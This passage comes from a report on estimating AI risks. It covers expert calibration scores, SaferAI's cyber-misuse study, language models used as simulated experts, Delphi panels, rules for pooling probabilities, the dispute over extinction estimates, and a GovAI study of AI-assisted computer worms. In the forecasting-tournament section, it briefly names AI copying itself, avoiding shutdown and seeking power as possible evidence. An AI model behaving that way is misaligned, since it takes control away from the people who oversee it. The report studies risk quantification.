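Here *N* is the number of seed questions, *sᵢ* is the share of true answers that fell in part *i* of the range, and *pᵢ* is the share that should have fallen there. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. This probability comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows two fictional experts who answered 20 seed questions.

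| | Below the range | Bottom to median | Median to top | Above the range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect result | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

Expert B is badly overconfident, since half the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Cooke multiplies the accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can always be "accurate" by giving ranges too wide to be useful. If B scores 3 for narrowness and A scores 1, A's weight is still 0.97 and B's is about 0.0004.

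Good seed questions are hard to find for AI risk. An analyst could ask how many hospitals reported ransomware last year, or how a new model scored on a test that its developer hasn't published yet. But someone who does well on those questions may still be wrong about an attack that has never happened. Seed questions seem worth including to catch experts like B, but they are weaker grounds for choosing between two well-calibrated experts who disagree about a catastrophe.

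### SaferAI's cyber study

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied SaferAI's four-factor equation to nine scenarios, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the effect of AI using a version of the IDEA protocol. These experts worked on only one scenario, in which experienced criminals steal and lock a small company's files and demand a ransom.

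The experts estimated ten factors in the scenario. For each factor, the team described five test tasks of increasing difficulty and asked what the factor's value would be if attackers had an AI model that could do tasks up to that level. Each expert therefore gave 50 estimates per round, all with ranges and reasons. The experts worked alone, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then worked alone again. Murray and colleagues say such a process takes weeks or months, which is why they didn't repeat it for the other eight scenarios.

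The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the test tasks got harder. Part of the difference may arise because a probability can't exceed 1, while one expert can estimate 50 attacking groups and another 5,000. But a hundredfold disagreement about the number of groups becomes a hundredfold disagreement about expected damage. When discussion time is short, it is probably best spent on the quantities.

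Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts were less sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they correlated the width of the stated range with the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert at 0.8 gave wide ranges mainly where she disagreed with the group, while the ranges of an expert at 0.08 were almost unrelated to disagreement. A low correlation may be a sign of overconfidence, or the expert may know something the others don't. Unlike Cooke's score, this measure compares experts only with each other, so it can't detect an error the whole group shares.

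Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI capability, which might have been a slip or might have reflected a belief that capability made no difference. An online form could flag such answers at once and prompt the expert to confirm or correct them.

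### Language models as stand-ins

For the other scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave the model descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and asked it to estimate each factor as each specialist would. In the ransomware scenario, where human estimates were also available, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

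Errors like that compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% too low, the estimate of expected damage would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the correct figure, or about 37 times too low. Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

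The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, and their ranges for total risk were narrower, especially at high levels of AI capability. They sometimes predicted less help from an AI model that could do a harder task, even though the team had told them it could do all the easier ones.

This caveat applies to the study's uplift findings because comparisons across the nine scenarios rest mostly on simulated experts. The best AI models of October 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline in seven scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by hobbyists. An AI model that could do every task in the two benchmarks raised the risk significantly further. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, and AI did not consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more. Within attacks, it tended to help most with getting in, running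 malicious code and doing the final damage, though this varied a lot.

In the two remaining scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, expected damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the experts' narrow ranges. Suppose the baseline has a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $41 million, which averages $5 million. An estimator who leaves out the rare large loss will report $1 million, an 80% fall in risk that has nothing to do with AI.

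Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They think the results can help with relative judgements, such as which risks deserve attention first, and hope that publishing numbers will let experts pinpoint where they disagree. That seems right, although the two falls show that even the direction of an effect can depend on how an estimator draws a range.

Lorenz and Fritz are more optimistic about simulated experts. They ran panels of five on two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and first tested whether the panels could predict AI systems' hidden scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.87 to 0.95. When the researchers hid the names and descriptions, the correlation on one benchmark was close to zero or negative, so the panels were using the evidence rather than just guessing a typical score.

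Lorenz and Fritz then compared the simulated panels with two human panels from an earlier SaferAI study. All the panels had estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed in developing malicious software with help from AI models of different abilities. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human panel by only 5.0 points, and the Claude panel differed from it by 12.8. GPT-5.1 must therefore have differed from the second human panel by at least 11.6 points, and the comparison can't show which human panel was right.

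It is also unclear how many distinct opinions a simulated panel contains. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", the average estimates moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude. They take this as a sign that the Delphi structure matters more than the roles. It may also mean that one model playing five roles is closer to one expert than to five.

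All of these tests used probabilities or success rates, which SaferAI's simulated experts had also estimated well. They didn't cover quantities such as the number of attackers, which the simulated experts had estimated badly. For now it seems reasonable to use language models to check questions for ambiguity, fill in less important probabilities and find out which inputs matter most. Lorenz and Fritz put the cost at about a thousandth of a human panel's, so an analyst can do this for every scenario and save the human experts for quantities and for steps that could change a decision.

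### A panel of 272 experts

In the autumn of 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a much larger Delphi study, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The experts considered 24 risks over three rounds, and 214 of them completed all three. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

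The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as before. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. Assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" safety measures, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%. They thought that users and the public were most vulnerable, but that AI developers and governments were most responsible for reducing the risks.

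Adding these risks together would be a mistake because the categories overlap. One AI-designed pandemic, for example, could count under both of the top two. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the catastrophes tended to happen together, that chance could be little higher than the largest single figure, about 22%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability and warn against inferring it.

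Experts could also read the definitions differently. One might have thought of $100 billion in fraud and another of a million deaths, and both would have counted as catastrophic. A loss of $50 billion fell into a gap between two levels. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic measures short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

The panel's makeup may have pushed the numbers up as well. The team invited 826 people through its own database and colleagues' recommendations, and 163 took part. Those most worried about AI may have been more likely to accept. The experts were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless argues that most risk-governance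 frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That comparison is valid only if the percentages are at least roughly accurate as probabilities. The study is more useful for deciding which scenarios an analyst should write first than for assigning probabilities to them.

### When discussion does not change minds

Delphi and IDEA assume that experts will learn from each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics ample opportunity to do so in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The worried group consisted of experts recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

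The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of even this small change came from events outside the discussions, as three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

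Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates the most. The institute illustrates a fairly strong crux with a worried participant whose estimate starts at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of an answer that would lower it to 6.2% and an 80% chance of one that would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by those chances, the two possible estimates average 25%, as they should, because if she expected the answer to raise or lower her estimate on average, she should have changed it already.

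One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%. Many other measures of AI capability and near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes.

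The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that many species died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. An analyst who collected only the evidence one group wanted might leave the other group's estimate unchanged.

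The groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The institute also asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including huge falls in population or well-being. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, a much smaller gap than on the narrow question about this century, where the groups differed by a factor of more than 160.

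## Combining estimates that disagree

After the experts submit their final estimates, the analyst usually has to pool them into a single number or distribution. The choice of pooling rule can decide whether a safeguard gets built. In a fictional example, five experts put the chance that criminals will use a new AI model to cause a $10 billion loss within a year at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. A safeguard would cost $0.5 billion and halve the chance of the loss, so it pays for itself only if the chance without it is above 10%.

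| Pooling rule | Pooled estimate | Expected loss prevented | Worth $0.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | $0.76 billion | Yes |
| Median | 5% | $0.25 billion | No |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.0% | $0.20 billion | No |

For the geometric mean of the odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds *o* = p/(1 − p), multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back:

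pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The odds here are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.042, which is a probability of 4.0%. The analyst should choose the rule for combining the estimates before she sees them, because if she chose it afterwards she would in effect be choosing the decision.

### What each rule assumes

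Averaging the probabilities is right if one of the five experts has the correct figure and each is equally likely to be that expert. The chance of the loss is then 15.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds that probabilities are the right scale for decisions. Expected losses are proportional to probabilities, so a planner should care more about whether the expert who said 50% has good grounds for that figure than about whether the least worried expert meant 0.1% or 0.0001%.

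One objection in the same essay is that geometric means can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives every event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the estimate for one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

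The mean has a different weakness, since one high answer can dominate it. In an example from the discussion of the essay, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. In an example from a reply, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence. Nine consider only the sequence's length and say about 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the estimates can be right in both.

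Very low answers have a large effect on the geometric mean. If the lowest of the five experts said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would stay at 15.2% and the median at 5%, but the geometric mean would fall from 4.0% to 1.0%. An answer of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero. This sensitivity helps if the expert who gave the low answer has strong evidence, but does harm if they were careless.

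The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean is that new evidence has the same effect before and after pooling. Suppose all five experts accept a test result that multiplies the odds of the loss by four. The geometric mean rises to 14.4% whether the experts update their own estimates before pooling or the analyst updates the pooled estimate. The arithmetic mean rises to 30% if the experts update and 42% if the analyst does. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that somebody could exploit such a gap by choosing when to disclose information.

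Mistaken or exaggerated estimates have little effect on the median, but it discards a lot of information. For example, it would still be 5% if the two highest answers were 6% and 7%.

No pooling rule has every property an analyst might want. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, lists three: keeping an estimate that all the experts share, making the pooled probability of an event depend only on their probabilities for that event, and giving the same result whether evidence arrives before or after pooling. Only weighted means have the first two, and they lack the third.

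On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the geometric mean did slightly better than the alternatives, with a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. But it barely distinguishes a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%, a difference that matters a great deal for catastrophes.

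### Shared and separate evidence

The right rule also depends on how much evidence the experts share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters saw the same flip, their pooled estimate should also be 2/3. If they saw separate flips of the coin and both came up heads, it should be 4/5. Both forecasters report 2/3 in either case, so the analyst has to find out whether they saw the same flip.

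Dietrich and List therefore favour geometric pooling when the experts have the same information but interpret it differently. When each expert has private evidence, they favour multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them. Each expert's evidence has then moved the odds away from a shared starting point, the prior, and the analyst has to apply all of those moves:

pooled odds = prior odds × (o₁ / prior odds) × … × (oₙ / prior odds)

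*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with two experts who both say 25%. If the prior was 10%, each has found evidence that triples the odds, and the pooled estimate is 50%. If the prior was 50%, each has found evidence *against* the event, and the pooled estimate is 10%. For the five experts, the prior makes an enormous difference:

| Prior | Pooled estimate if all the evidence is separate |
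|---|---|
| 1% | 93% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.09% |

Five experts who have read the same reports don't provide five independent pieces of evidence, so their combined estimate can look more precise than it is. Ha-Duong (2008) warns in *Hierarchical Fusion of Expert Opinion in the TBM* that treating climate experts' opinions as independent would overstate how precise the field's knowledge is.

On most panels, the experts share some of their evidence but not all of it. Extremizing is a compromise for such panels. The analyst pools the estimates, then moves the result towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power above 1. A power of 1.5 would lower the five experts' 4.0% to 0.9%.

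One argument for extremizing is that each expert has only part of the group's evidence, so the group should be more confident than its average member. Another is that random errors tend to push the mean towards 50%, which *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains happens because the probability scale stops at 0% and 100%. An expert whose considered view is 1% can err upwards by ten percentage points but downwards by only one.

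The direction of the push matters for rare events. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes extremizing as a push away from the prior, which is not always towards the nearest end of the scale. If the prior for the $10 billion loss was 1%, a pooled estimate of 4.0% means that the experts' evidence has on balance raised the estimated risk. Pushing away from 1% with the same strength would give 7.9%, about nine times the 0.9% from the usual method.

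Extremizing has had mixed results. Satopää and colleagues cite research in which it improved forecasts of international events. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score but worsened another score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. There is less reason to extremize after an IDEA discussion, because the experts have already shared much of their evidence.

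### Weighting by track record

The mean so far gives every expert equal weight. If the analyst dropped the expert who said 50%, the mean would fall to 6.5% and the safeguard would no longer be worthwhile. Dropping the one who said 0.1% instead would raise the mean to 19%. If the other four experts share the remaining weight equally, the safeguard is worthwhile as long as the 50% expert has at least 8% of the total weight.

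Weights can matter more than the pooling rule. On the Metaculus questions, switching from the mean to the geometric mean improved the unweighted score from 0.138 to 0.130. Keeping the mean but giving more weight to recently updated forecasts improved it to 0.122. Metaculus's own forecast, which also used forecasters' track records, scored 0.110, although it later lost this lead.

Track records are a good basis for weights when the experts have answered many similar questions. For a kind of loss that has never occurred, the analyst has only seed questions about other things, which can't show whether 5% or 20% is the better estimate. Dietrich and List also distinguish pooling to find the truth from pooling to represent a group fairly. A public body might weight its members equally for fairness, even if some have better records. For most threat models, it seems reasonable to give little weight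 to experts who fail the seed questions badly and equal weight to the rest, then check whether other plausible weights would change the decision.

### Keeping each expert's factors together

Experts usually estimate several factors in a threat model, and pooling each factor separately can produce a result that none of them believes. Suppose one expert puts a group's capability at 0.9 and its willingness at 0.1, and another says the reverse. Both put the chance of a successful attack at 0.09, so averaging their products also gives 0.09. But averaging capability and willingness separately gives 0.5 for each, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25, almost three times the risk that either expert sees.

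The gap is the covariance, a measure of how far the two factors rise and fall together across experts:

mean of (capability × willingness) = mean capability × mean willingness + covariance

Here the covariance is −0.16. Averaging the factors separately can also understate the risk. If one expert said 0.9 for both factors and the other 0.1 for both, the average of the products would be 0.41, but the product of the averages would still be 0.25.

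Murray and colleagues avoid this problem in their Monte Carlo sampling, a method in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for the inputs and records the results. It works as follows:

1. For each expert and each factor, the analyst fits a probability distribution to the expert's range and best guess.
2. The computer picks one expert at random, with equal chances for all.
3. It draws one value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
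4. It calculates the yearly damage from those values.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.

The results form a distribution of yearly damage. The analyst can read off its average, its upper end, or the chance that damage exceeds a given amount.

If the computer instead picked a new expert for each factor, a quarter of the draws in the two-expert example would multiply a capability of 0.9 by a willingness of 0.9, giving 0.81, nine times either expert's own estimate. Another quarter would give 0.01, and the average of all the draws would again be 0.25.

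Sampling also corrects a mistake analysts make when they multiply best guesses. Murray and colleagues give each quantity, such as the number of attacking groups, a curve running from a lowest value *a* through a most likely value *m* to a highest value *b*. The curve's mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If the lowest value is 50 groups, the most likely 200 and the highest 5,000, the mean is 975, almost five times the best guess.

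An analyst who uses Monte Carlo sampling still has to choose a pooling rule. Sampling each expert with equal probability is equivalent to averaging their distributions, so the five experts' pooled chance of a $10 billion loss would again be 15.2%. The advantage is that she can still see the disagreement if she looks at the whole distribution as well as its average.

A single expert may also believe that two factors are linked. She might think there is an even chance that AI makes attacks easy. If it does, she expects 100 groups to make one attempt each, with a 10% chance of success. If it doesn't, she expects 20 groups to make one attempt each, with a 2% chance. Her estimates average 5.2 successes. A simulation that draws the number of groups and their chance of success independently will average 60 groups at 6%, or 3.6 successes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this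 link. An analyst can include it by asking each expert for separate estimates for the two cases.

### When to keep rival models apart

Pooling makes sense when the experts agree on how the world works and differ on the numbers, but less sense when they disagree about how the world works. In the five-expert example, suppose the three lowest estimates come from people who think an attack still needs a skill that AI can't supply, and the two highest from people who think the new AI model supplies it. The first group's mean is about 2% and the second's is 35%, so the pooled estimate of 15.2% fits neither group's view.

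That figure also depends on which experts the analyst invited. Two of the five experts are in the second group, so the mean gives their model a weight of 40%. If the analyst added five experts from the first group with the same average estimate, that weight would fall to 20% and the pooled estimate to 8.6%, and the safeguard would no longer be worthwhile, even though the threat had not changed. The number of experts who hold a view is weak evidence that it is right, especially if they trained together or read the same papers.

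*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, found considerable differences between experts. It suggests that such differences may reflect different schools of thought, and that analysts may do best to keep the judgements separate and examine how each one affects the assessment. The same approach suits the worried forecasters and sceptics who argued about AI for eight weeks and finished with medians of 20% and 0.12%. The mean of those figures is about 10% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, but hardly any of the participants would recognize either number as their own view.

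An analyst should probably keep the experts' models separate when three conditions hold: the experts' ranges barely overlap, discussion has shown that the experts are using different models, and the models lead to different actions. If every model leads to the same safeguard, she can report that. Two or three models are usually enough, since planners can't prepare for a dozen. Each should have a short description of its main assumption, its own estimates and the evidence that would count against it.

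Someone still has to decide about the safeguard. If the second model has a probability *w* of being right, the chance of the loss is 2% × (1 − w) + 35% × w. This reaches the break-even 10% when *w* is about 24%, so the decision maker can consider whether there is at least a one in four chance that AI now supplies the missing skill. If there is no agreement on that either, the decision maker can look for measures that do acceptably well under both models.

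### Which disagreement is worth resolving

The largest disagreement isn't necessarily the most important one. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input at a time and sees how much the result moves. The low estimates differ by a factor of 50, from 0.1% to 5%, but the safeguard isn't worthwhile at either figure. In the other group, the safeguard is worthwhile at both 20% and 50%. The decision depends on whether AI supplies the missing skill.

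The value of information from resolving a disagreement is the expected gain from deciding with the new evidence, minus the expected gain from deciding without it. Suppose the planner gives the second model a 40% chance of being right. Without further evidence, she buys the safeguard, for an expected gain of $0.26 billion after its cost. If she could first learn which model was right, she would buy the safeguard only if it was the second, and would then gain $1.25 billion. Her expected gain would be 40% of that, or $0.5 billion. Learning which model is right is therefore worth up to about $0.24 billion, which is the money she would otherwise expect to waste on an unneeded safeguard.

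Real tests are sometimes wrong. If a test of the AI's skill gave the right answer 80% of the time under either model, it would be worth about $90 million. A test that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing for this decision, because the planner would buy the safeguard even if the result suggested that the AI lacked the skill. She should also subtract the cost of any delay, since an attack could come during the test.

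The same reasoning applies to each factor of a threat model. Experts tend to disagree most about quantities such as the number of attackers, but the analyst should still check whether settling that disagreement could change the decision.

### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI should not inform policy, however carefully analysts pool them. When they republished the essay in 2026, they judged the latest estimates no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

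Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can use past cases, as a car insurer does with the accidents of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also reason from a reliable theory. Physics helps scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. The remaining option is subjective judgement, and they worry that putting a number on a guess makes it seem more reliable than it is.

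They also worry about political legitimacy. Restricting the open release of AI models would burden companies and users, and in a democracy the government owes those people an explanation. It can't give one if the forecaster can't explain the number.

A single pooled probability of extinction is a poor basis for a costly law. The median expert estimate can change enormously with the answer format, and long argument barely brought the worried and sceptical forecasters closer together.

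Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, also sees probabilities as a complement to scenario planning. The accountability argument is strong for questions that resolve within a few years but much weaker for rare events. If 100 independent events each have a 0.1% chance of happening, there is a 90% chance that none of them happens. If each has a 1% chance, there is still a 37% chance that none happens, so seeing none happen is weak evidence about which forecaster was right. A correct forecast of extinction could not be scored at all, because nobody would be alive to do it.

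Another argument for explicit numbers is that they expose disagreement. Two experts can agree that a risk is "significant" when one means 1% and the other 30%. Murray and colleagues published their cyber estimates partly for this reason. Nuclear safety offers some evidence that a numerical analysis can be useful before anyone can trust its totals. Critics attacked the numbers in the American reactor safety study of 1975, and the regulator rejected part of its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the single large ones that regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with minor failures of this kind. However, the study drew on far more data about pumps and valves than anyone has about superintelligent AI.

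Narrower conditional questions are also easier to ground in evidence. Security experts have seen many break-ins, so they have some basis for estimating how often an intruder with a given AI tool would reach a hospital's backups. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has much less force against such an estimate. But splitting the question of extinction into narrower ones can just move the guesswork into the links between them. For example, an analyst might list several ways humanity could avoid disaster, estimate the probability that each fails given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply these probabilities. If the list leaves out a way to survive, the product will overstate the risk.

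Experts can also agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, because the analyst chose how to connect the answers. Asking each expert to estimate the total directly is therefore useful too. If an expert's estimates for the factors multiply to 0.2% but she puts the total at 5%, most of what worries her is missing from the model, or one of her estimates is wrong.

The last reply is that people who refuse to quantify a risk still rely on an unstated estimate. Anyone who rejects the $0.5 billion safeguard because its benefits don't justify the cost is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 10%. Stating that figure lets others challenge it. This is a good answer to anyone who treats inaction as neutral, since inaction also exposes people to a risk they may not accept. But it gives only an upper limit on the probability, and only for people who decide by comparing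 expected costs and benefits. A legislature might reject the same safeguard because it would restrict people's freedom for reasons many of them dispute, which doesn't imply any particular probability.

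## A worked case: AI-assisted computer worms

Putting numbers on a risk is easiest to justify when the question is narrow and the attack has happened before. Halstead and Righetti, at the research organisation GovAI, chose such a question for their study of computer worms, and worked from a scenario to a comparison of safeguards.

### The question

Halstead and Righetti asked how much the economic risk from data-damaging worms would rise if AI enabled attackers to write "elite exploits". Data-damaging worms wipe, lock or corrupt data on the computers they infect. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit elite if it needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker a high degree of control from a distance, and works against software on more than 10 million systems.

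They counted only economic damage, such as lost revenue and repair costs. They left out espionage, damage to physical equipment, and worms that rewrite themselves after release. The same AI capability could cause harm in these ways too, so their figures cover only part of the harm. Researchers in Toronto have since built an AI-driven prototype that spread across a test network without human help, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026).

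They chose worms partly because the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya may be the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever, and partly because the danger may be easier to test for. If a single skill holds back most would-be worm makers, a developer can test for that skill. An attack on a power grid needs many different skills, so a test of any one of them reveals little about the danger.

### Evidence for the bottleneck

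Halstead and Righetti argue that writing an elite exploit is much harder than all the other work of making a worm. Their best evidence is the Shadow Brokers leak. The stolen tools included elite exploits and led to the only two major worms since 2009. Another worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the stolen tools. It carried nothing destructive, and its developer shut it down after press attention.

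Market prices are further evidence that very few hobbyist hackers can write an elite exploit. Brokers pay roughly $1 million to $7 million for one. If even a small share of the world's million or so hobbyists could write them, the extra supply would drive that price down.

There is also evidence that the rest of the work is hard. Only states turned the leaked tools into destructive worms, and North Korea's attempt contained many errors. Halstead and Righetti reply that users were installing fixes, so slower groups had only about three months before the tools stopped being useful. They also expect an AI system that can write elite exploits to be good at the other programming tasks.

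They are unsure what the leak changed for North Korea and Russia. The two states may have been unable to write such exploits themselves. Or they may have been able to, but were saving their own for espionage and were willing to use leaked ones that would soon be worthless anyway. If the second account is right, AI that made exploits easy to produce would make capable states more willing to release worms. The risk model omits this effect because it holds willingness fixed when AI improves.

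Expert reviewers also described worms that might do comparable damage without an elite exploit. AI could make those possible sooner, so a developer that tests only for elite exploits could get its warning too late.

### The model and the historical record

The model divides attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states, based on the RAND scale of operations. For each group *i*, it multiplies capability by willingness:

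pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group could make such a worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would release it if able. The model then combines the groups and multiplies by the damage:

Expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

This covers only the first major attack in a year. A first attack might frighten companies into better security or inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti did not try to model either effect.

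In the model, all members of a group are equally capable, a simplification that fits badly when a new AI model helps some members and not others. Suppose there is an 85% chance that at least one professional hacker is willing, which corresponds to an average of about 1.9 willing hackers. If AI gives a random quarter of all professional hackers the ability, the average number who are both willing and able is 0.47, and the chance of at least one is 38%. An analyst who entered 0.25 as the group's capability would get 0.25 × 0.85, or only 21%.

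Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The NotPetya figure rests mainly on one academic study, which found losses of $1.8 billion at eight companies and $7.3 billion among their customers. Both worms could have done far more harm, but a researcher found a way to halt WannaCry within hours, and Russia designed NotPetya to hit Ukraine. Rough calculations for worst-case versions range from $6 billion to over $3 trillion, but Halstead and Righetti distrust the highest results and settle on about $150 billion as an upper bound for a worm today. They used a damage range of $1 billion to $150 billion in the model.

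The historical record gives a check on the results. Two attacks since 2009 each did at least $1 billion of damage, a rate of about 13% a year, and damage averaged on the order of $1 billion a year. Two events are very little evidence. If each of the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 had the same independent chance of an attack, a standard 95% interval for that chance would run from about 1.5% to 36%. The two attacks were also not independent, since they came less than seven weeks apart and used tools from the same leak. Counting them as one event would halve the rate to about 6%.

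### The survey

Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to compare two worlds. In the baseline, AI improves no further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI models enable 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time for three months, to find flaws and write elite exploits. Respondents were to assume that anyone could download these models, which had no safeguards.

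This condition is useful because someone could run the study. It also connects a test result to an amount of damage, which a hacking benchmark score alone can't do.

Of the 33 people invited to take the survey, 21 answered in the summer of 2025 and 17 in the following winter. Thirteen in each wave were superforecasters, which left eight experts in the first wave and four in the second. The team recruited experts it could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. Respondents read a 16-page briefing that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates to avoid influencing their answers. Unlike members of a Delphi panel, they could not discuss their answers and revise them.

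### How much the risk rises

| | Baseline | With elite exploits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026, median expert | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| The same, median superforecaster | about 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms in 2026, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 times |
| The same, median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 times |

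So both groups expected the risk to rise about three- to fivefold, which supports the claim that elite exploits are the bottleneck. The support is not fully independent, because the briefing that respondents read came from the people making the claim.

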